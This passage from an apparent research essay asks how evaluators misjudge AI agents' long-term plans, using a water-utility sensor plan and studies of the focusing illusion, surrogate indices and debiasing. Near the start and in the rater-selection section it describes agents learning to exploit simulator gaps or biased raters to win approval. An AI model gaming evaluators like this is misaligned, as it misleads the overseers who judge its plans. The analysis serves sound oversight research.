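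The argument that the AI has no incentive to exploit the simulator's errors is also weaker for plans than for product descriptions. A chatbot can't change how the simulator represents a television by lying to the customer. But an agent that proposes plans chooses what gets simulated. Over many rounds of training, it could learn that plans that neglect maintenance do well in a simulator that leaves out corrosion, even if it always describes them honestly.

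Simulated people can have similar gaps. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user may look reasonable but omit information needed to reproduce that user's behaviour. It proposes simulating a conversation from the description, comparing it with the real one, and revising the description to reduce the differences. This works when a real conversation exists, but there is no record yet of how the utility's pipes will fare without inspections.

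### Early measures in place of late ones

Economists and medical researchers face the same delay and often rely on surrogates, short-term measures that stand in for a long-term outcome. Cancer trials, for example, may use tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such measures into one forecast of the long-term outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. Older records show how the early measures relate to the eventual outcome, and a new experiment shows how the treatment changes the early measures. In the simplest case, the estimated long-term effect is

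Σ *b*ₖ × (*S*ₖ with treatment − *S*ₖ without treatment)

Here *S*ₖ is the average of early measure *k*, and *b*ₖ is that measure's weight as a predictor of the final outcome, estimated from the older records. A large early gain therefore doesn't automatically count for more just because it attracts attention.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The gains were much larger at first and later faded, so anyone who assumed that the average gain over the first six quarters would last would have predicted 11.7 points. The surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, using employment, earnings and welfare payments from the same six quarters and weights based on 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

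An evaluator of the sensor plan needs something close to this to avoid mistaking a good first year for a good decade. However, the early data had to cover enough time. With only one quarter of data, the surrogate index gave an estimate of 1.1 points.

The method also depends on strong assumptions. The comparison between treated and untreated people must be fair, the treatment must affect the final outcome only through the early measures, and the relation between early measures and final outcomes must be the same in the older records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that if the treatment affects the outcome in some other way, and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data alone are consistent with an effect of any size.

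They use online advertising to show what can go wrong. In past data, people who clicked on informative advertisements may have been more likely to buy the product. If a company then uses clicks to predict sales from clickbait, it will overestimate them. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, should reduce the error. They compare this to teaching to the test, where a school raises scores without improving what pupils can do later in life.

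The sensor plan would probably violate both assumptions. Wear on the pipes affects later costs without showing up in the first year's savings or bursts. The older records would come mostly from utilities with inspectors, where few bursts in one year may mean that the pipes are well maintained. After the inspections stop, the same number of bursts may only mean that the pipes haven't failed yet.

The utility could add a better measure by digging up a few pipes each year and checking their thickness. But somebody would have to think of doing this, which again requires attention to the background condition.

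Plans that continue for years are also harder to judge from early outcomes. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier work used surrogates to estimate the long-term effects of short treatments. A job programme may last a few months, but the utility would skip inspections every year, so the first year's results would reflect only a small part of the plan.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early measures that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. This could help evaluators rate familiar kinds of plans. Rewarding an AI agent directly for the surrogate index would be riskier, because the agent could learn to improve only the early measures.

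### Checking evaluators without rewarding the agent

Developers could also use outcomes to assess evaluators but not to reward the agent. They would collect evaluators' scores for a set of plans, wait for the results, and see which evaluators had predicted well. They could then give those evaluators more influence, or train the others. The agent's reward for a new plan would still depend only on a forecast.

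Such a check could reveal a focusing illusion. If evaluators scored a plan's gains and losses separately, developers might find that the evaluators consistently gave delayed losses half the proper weight. For the sensor plan, a developer could then correct a score of 10 − 6 to 10 − 12. The developer could not make this correction from a single score of +4, because a plan with a gain of 4 and no losses would get the same score.

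Timing also matters. Suppose three evaluators score the sensor plan. The first weighs the wear correctly and arrives at −2, the second gives it half the correct weight and arrives at +4, and the third ignores it and arrives at +10.

| When developers check | Measured result | Error of the evaluator who said −2 | Error of the evaluator who said +4 | Error of the evaluator who said +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
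| After 1 year | +10 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| After 11 years, with wear included | −2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

If developers checked after a year, they would promote the evaluator who had ignored the wear. They would make the same mistake after eleven years if nobody had measured the wear.

This approach addresses the objection to outcome feedback by meeting the main condition that Farquhar and colleagues set, that approval for an action must not depend on observing that action's consequences. Today's plan might affect how evaluators score later plans, but myopic training gives the agent no credit for later scores, so it has no incentive to produce a misleading outcome to influence its evaluators.

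A flawed measure could still influence training if developers used it to choose evaluators. In the loan task, a rater who preferred summaries whose tone matched the applicant's nationality, perhaps without realising it, would have predicted the rewards better than a fair rater. Developers who selected raters by how well they predicted rewards would have given the biased rater more influence, and the agent could then have earned approval for biased summaries in a single step.

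Developers can reduce this risk by testing evaluators on decisions that people made before the agent existed, and by checking the outcome measure for gaps before using it. If they also choose the evaluators before training starts, the agent's own results can't affect the choice. This avoids most of the objection, but it means testing evaluators on old plans. Records of past maintenance decisions could help developers identify who is likely to judge the sensor plan well, but would be much less useful for identifying who can judge a strategy that no utility has tried.

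## Whether the error carries over from predicted happiness to the rating of plans

A developer who tests evaluators on old maintenance decisions learns how well they forecast repair bills and burst pipes. Most of the evidence for the focusing illusion comes from a different task, in which people forecast feelings. If the illusion arose only because forecasters forget how people adapt, it wouldn't affect evaluators of the sensor plan, because repair bills and burst pipes don't depend on how people adapt.

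In the most useful studies here, people judge events in the world, and researchers change only what they show those people.

### Cars that won't start

The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran a similar study, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). They gave students and experienced garage mechanics diagrams, called fault trees, that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches such as a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems".

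Some of the mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches. They imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Others did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. The cases that belonged to the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

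This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of misplaced attention. The question wasn't about feelings, and both groups of mechanics presumably knew about the same amount about cars. Ignorance could make both groups wrong, but it wouldn't make their answers depend on which diagram they saw.

If an evaluator treated the wear on the utility's pipes as the mechanics treated the missing branches, the wear would get half its proper weight and the sensor plan would score +4. (The overtime experiment also implied a weight of about one-half, but that is probably a coincidence, since one study measured likelihoods and the other measured effort.) The evaluator might well do worse than the mechanics, because their tree still had a branch for other problems, which reminded them that the list was incomplete, and an AI system's proposal may have no such reminder.

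Nobody compared the experiment's answers with records of why cars actually fail, so the "half" is measured against what other mechanics thought rather than the true figure. The two groups can't both have been right, but the group that saw the full tree could have given the worse answers, if a long list of faults makes people assign too many cases to the rare ones.

### Why a more detailed description seems more likely

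Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained findings of this kind by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis *H*, as against an alternative *A*, is

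*P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)]

Here *s* is support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer description usually brings more to mind, so people judge it more likely. Tversky and Koehler call listing the specific cases "unpacking".

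Suppose an evaluator compares "the sensor plan runs into serious trouble" with "the sensor plan goes well". If the first description has a support of 2 and the second a support of 6, the judged chance of trouble is 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. If the proposal instead mentions "trouble from faulty sensors, unnoticed wear, a shortage of repair crews or anything else", and this raises the support for trouble to 4, the judged chance becomes 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, although the plan is the same. A proposal that listed the ways to succeed would lower the judged chance of trouble.

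Their experiments confirmed both predictions. They also confirmed that when people judge several possibilities separately, the probabilities they give tend to add up to more than 100%.

People might reasonably infer that drowning is common if a researcher mentions it. To test whether this explained the results, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. A phone number contains no hint about family size, so people seem to have given too much weight to whichever number they were considering.

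The overestimate was smaller when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. A developer might therefore do a little better by asking, "Out of 100 utilities that did this, how many would regret it?" This would not remove the error, because the mechanics made it even when thinking about 100 cases.

Support theory is hard to reconcile with the focusing model described earlier. People gave a payment less weight when Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues split it into instalments, but gave a branch of a fault tree more weight when Fischhoff and colleagues split it. This may be because participants in the first study could see every instalment and its exact amount, so splitting the payment only made each part look small, whereas splitting a cause reminds people of failures they had not thought of. If so, a table showing a loss of 1.2 units in each of ten years might do little to change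 an evaluator's mind about the sensor plan, while a sentence naming leaking joints, seized valves and thinning iron mains might do more.

### Newer and larger samples

Some of this research is decades old and used small groups of students, so replications matter. The most relevant replication concerns partition dependence, the tendency for estimates to depend on how a question divides up the possibilities.

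In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) compared pairs of questions with the same meaning. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and pulls estimates towards one-half. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities and pulls estimates towards one-seventh.

Ding and Feldman (2025) asked 603 Americans such questions in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. The table gives the participants' average estimates and the difference between the wordings in standard deviations.

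| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Wording that suggests several possibilities | Difference | Difference in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular day is the hottest | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.25 | 0.55* |
| A particular team wins the scoring title | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.15 | 0.55* |
| A particular share rises the most | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.08 | 0.55* |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
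| An applicant gets a job offer | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

*One figure for all three questions together.

Every difference is in the predicted direction, including the one for the weekday question, where thinking of seven separate days should raise the estimate. But the differences are all smaller than in the original, and the one for shares could easily be due to chance. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as mixed. The wording of a question clearly can shift a forecast, but by less than the early studies suggested.

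Answers to the job question suggest another error that matters for plans, which is giving too little weight to a statistic after reading a vivid description. Participants knew that the company would hire 10 out of 100 applicants. They then read part of a letter describing one applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. With either wording, their average estimate of her chances was around five times the hiring rate or more. A good letter should raise the estimate, though nobody can say by exactly how much. If participants did underweight the hiring rate, that error was much larger than the effect of the wording.

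Ding and Feldman also looked at choices. Participants could take $10 for certain or bet on the share to win $50, and about the same proportion bet with each wording (21.0% and 23.8%). This is weak evidence that decisions are less prone to the error than estimates, because the money was hypothetical and there was little error to carry over. The bet was on the same share as in the third row of the table, where the wording hardly moved the estimates either. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which 300 children and adults chose sweets from bowls that grouped the varieties differently. The grouping did not affect what adults chose.

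The evidence is also mixed for distinction bias, in which people who compare two options side by side exaggerate how much the difference will matter. This bias could affect AI training, since evaluators often pick the better of two proposals. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. In the first, people who compared the options overpredicted how much happier an author would be after selling 160 books instead of 80, or 240 instead of 160. They did not make this error when comparing 80 books with none, which is a difference in kind. The second experiment, about copying out positive or negative words, did not consistently reproduce the bias. Since both experiments were about happiness, they add little evidence that the error carries over to the rating of plans.

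### Knowledge helps, but only partly

Some of the best evidence against a simple transfer comes from people who know the subject. Mechanics did better than other people with the incomplete fault tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased when a list left out major causes, although they still didn't adjust fully. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* likewise reports that partition dependence shrank as people knew more about the subject. But its final study found the bias even among top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping other people estimate probabilities.

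These results suggest that knowing about water pipes protects an evaluator from this error more than knowing about biases does. A water engineer should rate the sensor plan more accurately than a member of the public would, and possibly more accurately than a psychologist would.

Garage mechanics also get an unusual amount of feedback, because they soon find out whether a repair worked. If they still missed about half of what the diagram left out, evaluators of ten-year plans, who almost never see the results, are unlikely to do better. But the mechanics were filling in an unfamiliar form. With an actual car, they might check the ignition out of habit without estimating anything.

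### People's forecasts for their own projects

The best-known error about plans is the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own projects to finish sooner than similar projects have, even when they know about the earlier delays. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the error in 1979, thought people concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect the record of similar ones. That would be a focusing illusion about events, with the project's steps as the salient feature and past delays as the background condition.

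When people's projects finish later than they forecast, this is weaker evidence about evaluators than it seems. The forecasters may have been hopeful, or may have wanted somebody to approve the budget, and the late finish doesn't show which. An evaluator who scores someone else's proposal has less reason to be hopeful.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Evaluators' scores for AI proposals are more direct evidence if someone then carries out the proposals. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out 43 research ideas about how to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. Expert reviewers had scored all 43 as written proposals in an earlier study.

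The team then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher who had chosen its general topic. Each researcher carried out the project and wrote a four-page paper, which took 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who or what came up with the idea, and each project got four or five reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10 and the correlation between the ideas' scores before and after the project.

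| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure, although with so few projects these final differences could be due to chance. It is harder to explain by chance why scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

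For human ideas, the reviewers' average forecast of effectiveness was almost exactly right, but their scores were almost uncorrelated with how well each idea worked. The weak correlation is more worrying for anyone who wants to train a system on foresight, because a reward model could learn little of value from such scores.

That reading needs some caution, because small samples and noisy reviews can both hide a real correlation. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.48 and 0.32. The reviewers may have had some foresight, which the study was too small to detect.

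Some evidence suggests that the first reviewers went wrong because of what they paid attention to. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by topic. Before the projects, reviewers rarely discussed the details of the experiments and almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons, heavy use of resources and whether the method would work elsewhere. Afterwards, reviewers raised all of these. One complained that a method was very expensive to run, which someone might have worked out from the proposal.

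One AI idea called for native speakers of several languages to rate the results, and this was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human checking as a weakness. The first reviewers had been impressed by a prominent feature without asking whether there would be time and money for it. Researchers made the same kind of change to six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. These changes don't explain the main result, though, since the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas after the team removed those six.

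Other explanations are just as plausible. The later reviewers had results and code to look at, so they commented on them. Some of the first reviewers also seem to have answered a different question. One admitted that the outcome was hard to predict and wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". This reviewer judged how good the idea would be if it worked, a misreading much like the one in the election study.

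A general tendency to focus on benefits also can't explain why AI ideas lost 1.88 points for effectiveness while human ideas lost 0.05. Something about the AI ideas in particular must have misled reviewers, perhaps ambitious features that stood out, confident writing, or flaws that reviewers didn't know enough to spot. The ratings didn't match the outcomes, but the team didn't vary what the proposals stressed, so the study can't show that misplaced attention was the reason.

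### Everyday plans that looked fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people reviewing an AI agent's plans. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an old model, for six simulated tasks such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Depending on the group, people could edit the plan, supervise each step, do both or do neither.

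He et al. asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans, and the same percentage trusted the flawed ones.

The average makes people's judgment look slightly worse than it was, because the experts graded the plans strictly. They counted the credit-card plan as flawed, but it still worked at least 72% of the time for people who couldn't edit it, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. Between 80% and 89% of people trusted this plan, although it failed every time without editing.

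Letting people edit the plans helped less than one might hope. With editing, the currency plan succeeded for 10% to 13% of users. Some people also made correct plans worse. For setting an alarm, the success rate was 89% to 95% when nobody could edit the plan and 75% to 82% when people could.

Like the sensor plan, the currency plan sounds sensible but fails because of a condition the reader has to supply. The tutorial explained the plan format, so some users may have known the rule about one action per step and failed to apply it. Others may never have understood the rule, or may have skimmed the plan to finish sooner. The study by He and colleagues did not vary which part of a plan stood out, so it shows that users missed errors but not that misplaced attention was the reason. The result is discouraging because the consequences arrived within minutes, which should have made these plans much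 easier to judge than ten years of pipe wear. It is also less relevant to long-term plans, because users did not have to weigh early gains against later losses.

The fault-tree and wording experiments show that attention changes judgments about events, but their participants weren't rating plans. The studies of AI proposals used real ratings of plans, but they don't show why those ratings were wrong. On this evidence, the error seems likely to carry over to the rating of plans, though how much is unknown.

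### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better experiment would give evaluators plans whose results somebody has already recorded, and would randomly change which feature each description stressed.

Suppose researchers collected 100 maintenance changes that utilities made at least eleven years ago and wrote two descriptions of each, both containing the same facts. One would open with the early saving and chart it. The other would open with the work the utility planned to stop and chart how many worn pipes inspectors had been finding each year. Every evaluator would answer the more precise of the two questions suggested earlier.

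The researchers would then fit two equations:

score = *a* + *w*₁ × early gain − *w*₂ × neglected work

result = *b* + *v*₁ × early gain − *v*₂ × neglected work

The first gives the weights that evaluators used, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The second gives the weights that predict what actually happened, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The weight that evaluators gave to the background condition, relative to the weight it deserved, is

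(*w*₂ / *w*₁) ÷ (*v*₂ / *v*₁)

A value of 1 means evaluators balanced the two features correctly. A value of 0.5 means they gave the neglected work half its proper weight, an error large enough to make them approve the sensor plan. The researchers would calculate this value separately for each version of the descriptions.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The value is about 1 with both versions | Evaluators weigh these plans well |
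| The value is well below 1 and the same with both versions | Ignorance, impatience, or a saving that stands out however anyone presents it |
| The value differs between the versions | Emphasis changed the weights, and at least one version led evaluators astray |

Only the last result would clearly show an error of attention, and even then evaluators might have taken the emphasis as a hint from someone who knew the plan. The researchers could address this as Tversky and Koehler did, by making the emphasis obviously meaningless. For instance, they could tell evaluators that a coin toss had decided which feature came first.

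The number of evaluators depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations in the average score for a plan, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a shift of 0.3, which is about the size of the error in the California study, this comes to about 175 per group, or 350 in all. A shift of 0.25, like the one Ding and Feldman found for the hottest day, would need about 250 per group. Much larger errors would be easy to find. If evaluators' scores for the sensor plan had a standard deviation of 5 units, an error that moved the average from −2 to +4 would show up with about a dozen people per group.

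Comparing experts with other people takes a larger sample. If emphasis shifted the scores of ordinary evaluators by 0.3 standard deviations and did not affect water engineers, researchers would need about 350 people in each of four groups to detect the difference reliably. Few researchers could recruit the 700 water engineers this requires, but they would need fewer if each engineer scored many plans.

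Finding suitable plans is the harder problem. Utilities have results only for changes that somebody approved, and those changes presumably looked good at the time. Plans with an obvious drawback would be missing from the records, which could distort the weights that seem to predict success.

Si and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning ideas at random and having people carry them out whether or not reviewers liked them. They also released their data, so another team could run a first version of the experiment on the same 43 ideas, writing one description of each that stresses what is new about it and another that stresses what the work would require. If 350 reviewers scored four ideas each, every description would get about 16 reviews. The reviews would cost $70,000 at the $50 each that Si and colleagues paid for reviews of the finished projects. Forty-three ideas would give only a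 rough estimate of the correct weights, but the comparison between the two descriptions would be much more precise, and it doesn't depend on knowing the outcomes. The team would have to exclude reviewers who recognised an idea, since some of the projects have become published papers. The projects took months, not years, so a second experiment would have to look at slower consequences such as worn pipes.

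## Whether evaluators can be helped to weigh background conditions

Researchers could use such experiments to test remedies as well as to measure the error. Psychologists have already tried several remedies on people who forecast their own feelings. In one, called defocusing, they prompt people to think about things other than the event they are asked about before making a forecast. An evaluator of the water utility's sensor plan might similarly begin by thinking about what the pipe inspectors do all year.

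### A diary of an ordinary day

The best-known exercise comes from *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000). In the first study, 88 football fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech predicted how happy they would be after a game between the two universities, one or two months away. Before predicting, about half filled in a "diary" of a day shortly after the game, which seemed to belong to a separate study. They estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as studying and eating, then wrote down what they would be doing in each of the 24 hours.

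Fans who had filled in the diary expected the result to affect their happiness less over the next three days, and expected to think about the game less. The diary made no reliable difference to how they expected to feel immediately after the game.

Nobody recorded how these fans actually felt, so the researchers ran a second study two years later. Over five weeks, 263 fans at the same universities rated their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays. Whether their team had won or lost on Saturday made no reliable difference to their ratings. Some of the fans also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of the 283 thoughts listed after game weekends were about the game. The milder forecasts in the first study were therefore probably more accurate, but the two studies involved different people and different games.

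The third study followed the same people throughout, but only 27 of them. Virginia won the game, and the fans rated their happiness the next day. Fans who hadn't filled in the diary had predicted a rise of 1.43 points on a nine-point scale, but their happiness fell by 0.14. The diary group had predicted a rise of 0.08 and their happiness fell by 0.54, so their prediction error was about 60% smaller.

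The statistical evidence for that reduction is weak. If the diary had no effect, chance would produce a difference between the two errors at least this large about one time in ten (*p* = .10). The team got a much stronger result (*p* < .005) by testing whether the control group's forecast differed from the other three averages. But that test could give a significant result even if the diary made forecasts milder without making them more accurate. The diary group also started out happier (7.46 against 6.71), which left less room on the scale to predict a rise. That difference may have been due to chance, but it could have made the diary look more effective than it was.

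In the last two studies, Wilson and colleagues examined why the diary changes forecasts. It might remind people that other activities will distract them from the event, or that feelings from those activities will cancel out feelings about the event. In the fourth study, 73 students imagined an accident that killed several astronauts. Some first filled in a diary of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and others filled in a diary of only neutral activities, such as cooking. Neutral activities shouldn't cancel out sadness, yet both diaries made forecasts milder by about the same amount. The researchers concluded that distraction was the better explanation.

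The fifth study checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The diary covered a typical weekday, so its date didn't hint at a link with the forecast. The 62 students imagined the United States winning a war against Iraq. Those who had filled in the diary predicted an average rise in happiness of 1.08 points over four days, and the others predicted 2.16. Nobody in the diary group guessed that the diary was meant to make their forecasts milder.

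If distraction is the right explanation, a diary of their own day would do little to help evaluators judge the sensor plan, because the pipes wear just as fast when people are distracted. The procedure might still help if evaluators described an ordinary year at the utility before reading the proposal, so that they had the inspectors in mind when they read about the saving.

Wilson and colleagues suspect that people focus more narrowly when they forecast the distant future. They cite a study in which people estimated how many hours they would spend on various activities. People allowed for how busy they would be when the estimate was for the following week, but less so when it was for a week a year away. An evaluator of an eleven-year plan may therefore need more help weighing background conditions than a football fan does.

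### Milder forecasts and better forecasts

In *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, Hoerger, Quirk and colleagues (2010) later tested the diary on a more important event, the 2004 US presidential election. They asked 57 students to predict how happy they would be two weeks after the election. Half of them first spent three minutes listing what they did on a typical weekday, then rated how long each activity took and how much they enjoyed it. George W. Bush won, and the table compares the 37 students who supported his opponent, John Kerry, with the fans in the third football study.

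| Group | Predicted change in happiness | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football fans, no diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Football fans, diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |
| Kerry supporters, no diary | −2.61 | −0.94 | 1.67 |
| Kerry supporters, diary | −0.89 | −0.63 | 0.26 |

Among Kerry supporters, the diary group's error was 84% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .03), although each group had fewer than 20 people. The 20 Bush supporters predicted a rise of 0.85 and experienced one of 0.60, so there was little error for the diary to correct.

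Hoerger and colleagues also found that Kerry supporters who considered the election more important made more extreme predictions and larger errors. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, had no relation to their predictions. Those with better working memories recovered from the defeat more easily but hadn't expected to, so their errors were larger if anything. If the same is true of evaluators, a developer would gain little by choosing people with good working memories, and could expect the largest errors on the plans that evaluators care about most.

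Other tasks have also made forecasts milder, which makes it less clear what the diary does. In experiments by Sevdalis and Harvey (2009), described by Hoerger and colleagues, a diary, a mood-monitoring task and a set of anagrams all had this effect. Sevdalis and Harvey argued that any demanding task uses up the mental resources people need to make an extreme forecast. The diary reduced the error by about 37% more than the other tasks did, but this difference could be due to chance. Hoerger and colleagues doubt Sevdalis and Harvey's explanation, partly because working memory was unrelated to forecasts in their own study and partly because people in an earlier experiment made worse forecasts when they had to do something else at the same time.

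Anagrams can't remind people of background conditions, but they could still make these forecasts more accurate. Football games and elections have little lasting effect on most people's happiness, so anything that moves forecasts of that effect towards zero will improve them.

Making ratings less extreme isn't enough for the sensor plan. Suppose an evaluator would score it at +4, and an exercise halves that to +2. The new score is closer to the true value of −2, but the evaluator still approves the plan. To change the verdict, the exercise has to make the evaluator give more weight to the losses. A developer who tests a remedy should include plans that look good but are bad and plans that look bad but are good, and should give a comparison group anagrams instead of the remedy.

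### Lists that didn't help

Several exercises have failed to reduce the focusing illusion when people forecast life with an illness or disability. Walsh (2009) reviews these studies in *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*. In one from 2001, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to judge how paraplegia, the loss of a leg below the knee or partial blindness would affect various areas of life. People predicted a worse quality of life after this exercise than before it.

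Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried again in 2005 with more concrete activities, which didn't make forecasts milder either. Asking people to predict how their experience of the disability would change over time did help. The team concluded that people's failure to foresee how they would adapt explained the error better than a focusing illusion did.

A study by Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007) was more encouraging. According to Walsh, people made less extreme forecasts about living with HIV after considering a day in the life of someone who has it. Hoerger and colleagues add that a diary worked better in that research than thinking about how others would react.

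Walsh then ran four experiments that help explain why some exercises work and others don't. In one, 196 people predicted how happy they would be after living with multiple sclerosis for a year. Some first rated how the illness would affect eight everyday activities, including travel, paying bills and watching television. On a scale where 5 meant no change, people who had rated the activities predicted a happiness of 2.65, compared with 2.52 for those who hadn't. Neither this difference nor the one on a second scale, from "not happy" to "very happy", was reliable.

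The choice of activities may explain this result. People who used the first scale expected the illness to worsen five of the eight activities, so the list mostly reminded them of further harm.

The other three experiments used a different list. Participants first rated how an event would affect eight personal qualities, such as how trustworthy, friendly or boring they would be. The table gives their forecasts on scales for rating how much they would change.

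| Event | Forecast without the exercise | Forecast after the exercise | Score that means no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis, happiness | 2.61 | 3.86 | 5 |
| Multiple sclerosis, quality of life | 26.4 | 37.4 | 50 |
| Winning £8 million, happiness | 6.93 | 6.39 | 5 |

All three forecasts moved towards no change. Walsh thinks participants noticed that much about themselves would stay the same. But in the first two experiments, the exercise had no reliable effect when people used an ordinary scale that didn't mention change. Walsh also accepts that participants may have expressed some of the illness's effects in their earlier answers and so interpreted the last question more narrowly. None of the experiments measured how happy people with multiple sclerosis are, so they can't show that the milder forecasts were more accurate.

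A follow-up to the 2005 disability study leaves the matter just as uncertain. In *Sawang-sinawang*, Hikmiah and Rahajeng (2020) asked 196 Indonesian students to imagine a permanent disability and predict their quality of life from 0 to 100. Students who listed three things that would get worse, three that would stay the same and three that would get better gave an average of 49.9. The average was 45.0 for those who rated eight everyday events, and 39.6 for those who rated the five activities that had taken up most of the previous day, the exercise most like a diary.

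Hikmiah and Rahajeng conclude that listing changes both for better and for worse works best. However, every student did one of the three exercises and nobody rated their life beforehand, so all three exercises could have made forecasts worse. Asking for three improvements also implies that there must be some.

Two questions from these studies might help people evaluate plans. The first is how things will change over time. Asking this about disability reminds people of adaptation, and asking it about the sensor plan could remind them of wear. An evaluator who has to say what the pipes will be like in years 2, 5 and 10 is more likely to notice that they are getting worse. The second question is what would stay the same. Under the sensor plan, the pipes would keep wearing out at the same rate, but nobody would repair them early.

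### Remedies for late projects

Researchers have also tried to correct the planning fallacy in people's forecasts for their own projects, for example by having them break a task into steps. In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate*, Kruger and Evans (2004) found that people who listed the parts of a task, such as Christmas shopping, gave longer and more realistic estimates.

This remedy could miss the main problem with the sensor plan, which is wear on the pipes. Listing the plan's steps (buying the sensors, installing them and training staff to read them) might reveal that the saving will be smaller or later than promised, but pipe wear isn't one of those steps. Wilson and colleagues' suggestion is closer to what an evaluator needs. They would have people think about events outside the task that could delay it, such as other assignments or a visit from their parents.

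Evaluators could also imagine how a project might go wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) found that this did little to improve people's predictions about their own tasks, because they tended to dismiss the pessimistic scenarios. People took these scenarios more seriously when predicting how long someone else would take. Evaluators judge proposals that aren't their own, so the exercise may work better for them. But they could still overlook the failure that matters. With the sensor plan, they would more readily think of broken sensors and missed alarms than of pipes that get slightly thinner each year.

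The third remedy is to start from the record of similar projects. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that students who only recalled how long past assignments had taken were still too optimistic about the next one. The bias disappeared when students also worked out how that experience applied to the next assignment.

Walsh found something similar with illness. Participants made less extreme forecasts when they learned the happiness levels of people with a condition, but this information had less effect when it came with a description of the condition. In Ding and Feldman's experiment, a good letter likewise led people to estimate the applicant's chance of being hired as far above the known hiring rate. A developer might therefore show evaluators the record and ask for a provisional score before they read the proposal.

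Suppose 20 utilities ended routine inspections and lost an average of 3 units each over the next eleven years. An evaluator who sees this record would start at −3 and need a good reason to give the sensor plan a positive score. But someone could just as easily collect results from 20 utilities that installed sensors. If most of them kept their inspectors, the average might be a gain of 5 units. Whoever chooses the comparison has to notice that the plan ends inspections as well as adding sensors.

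### Critiques and debate

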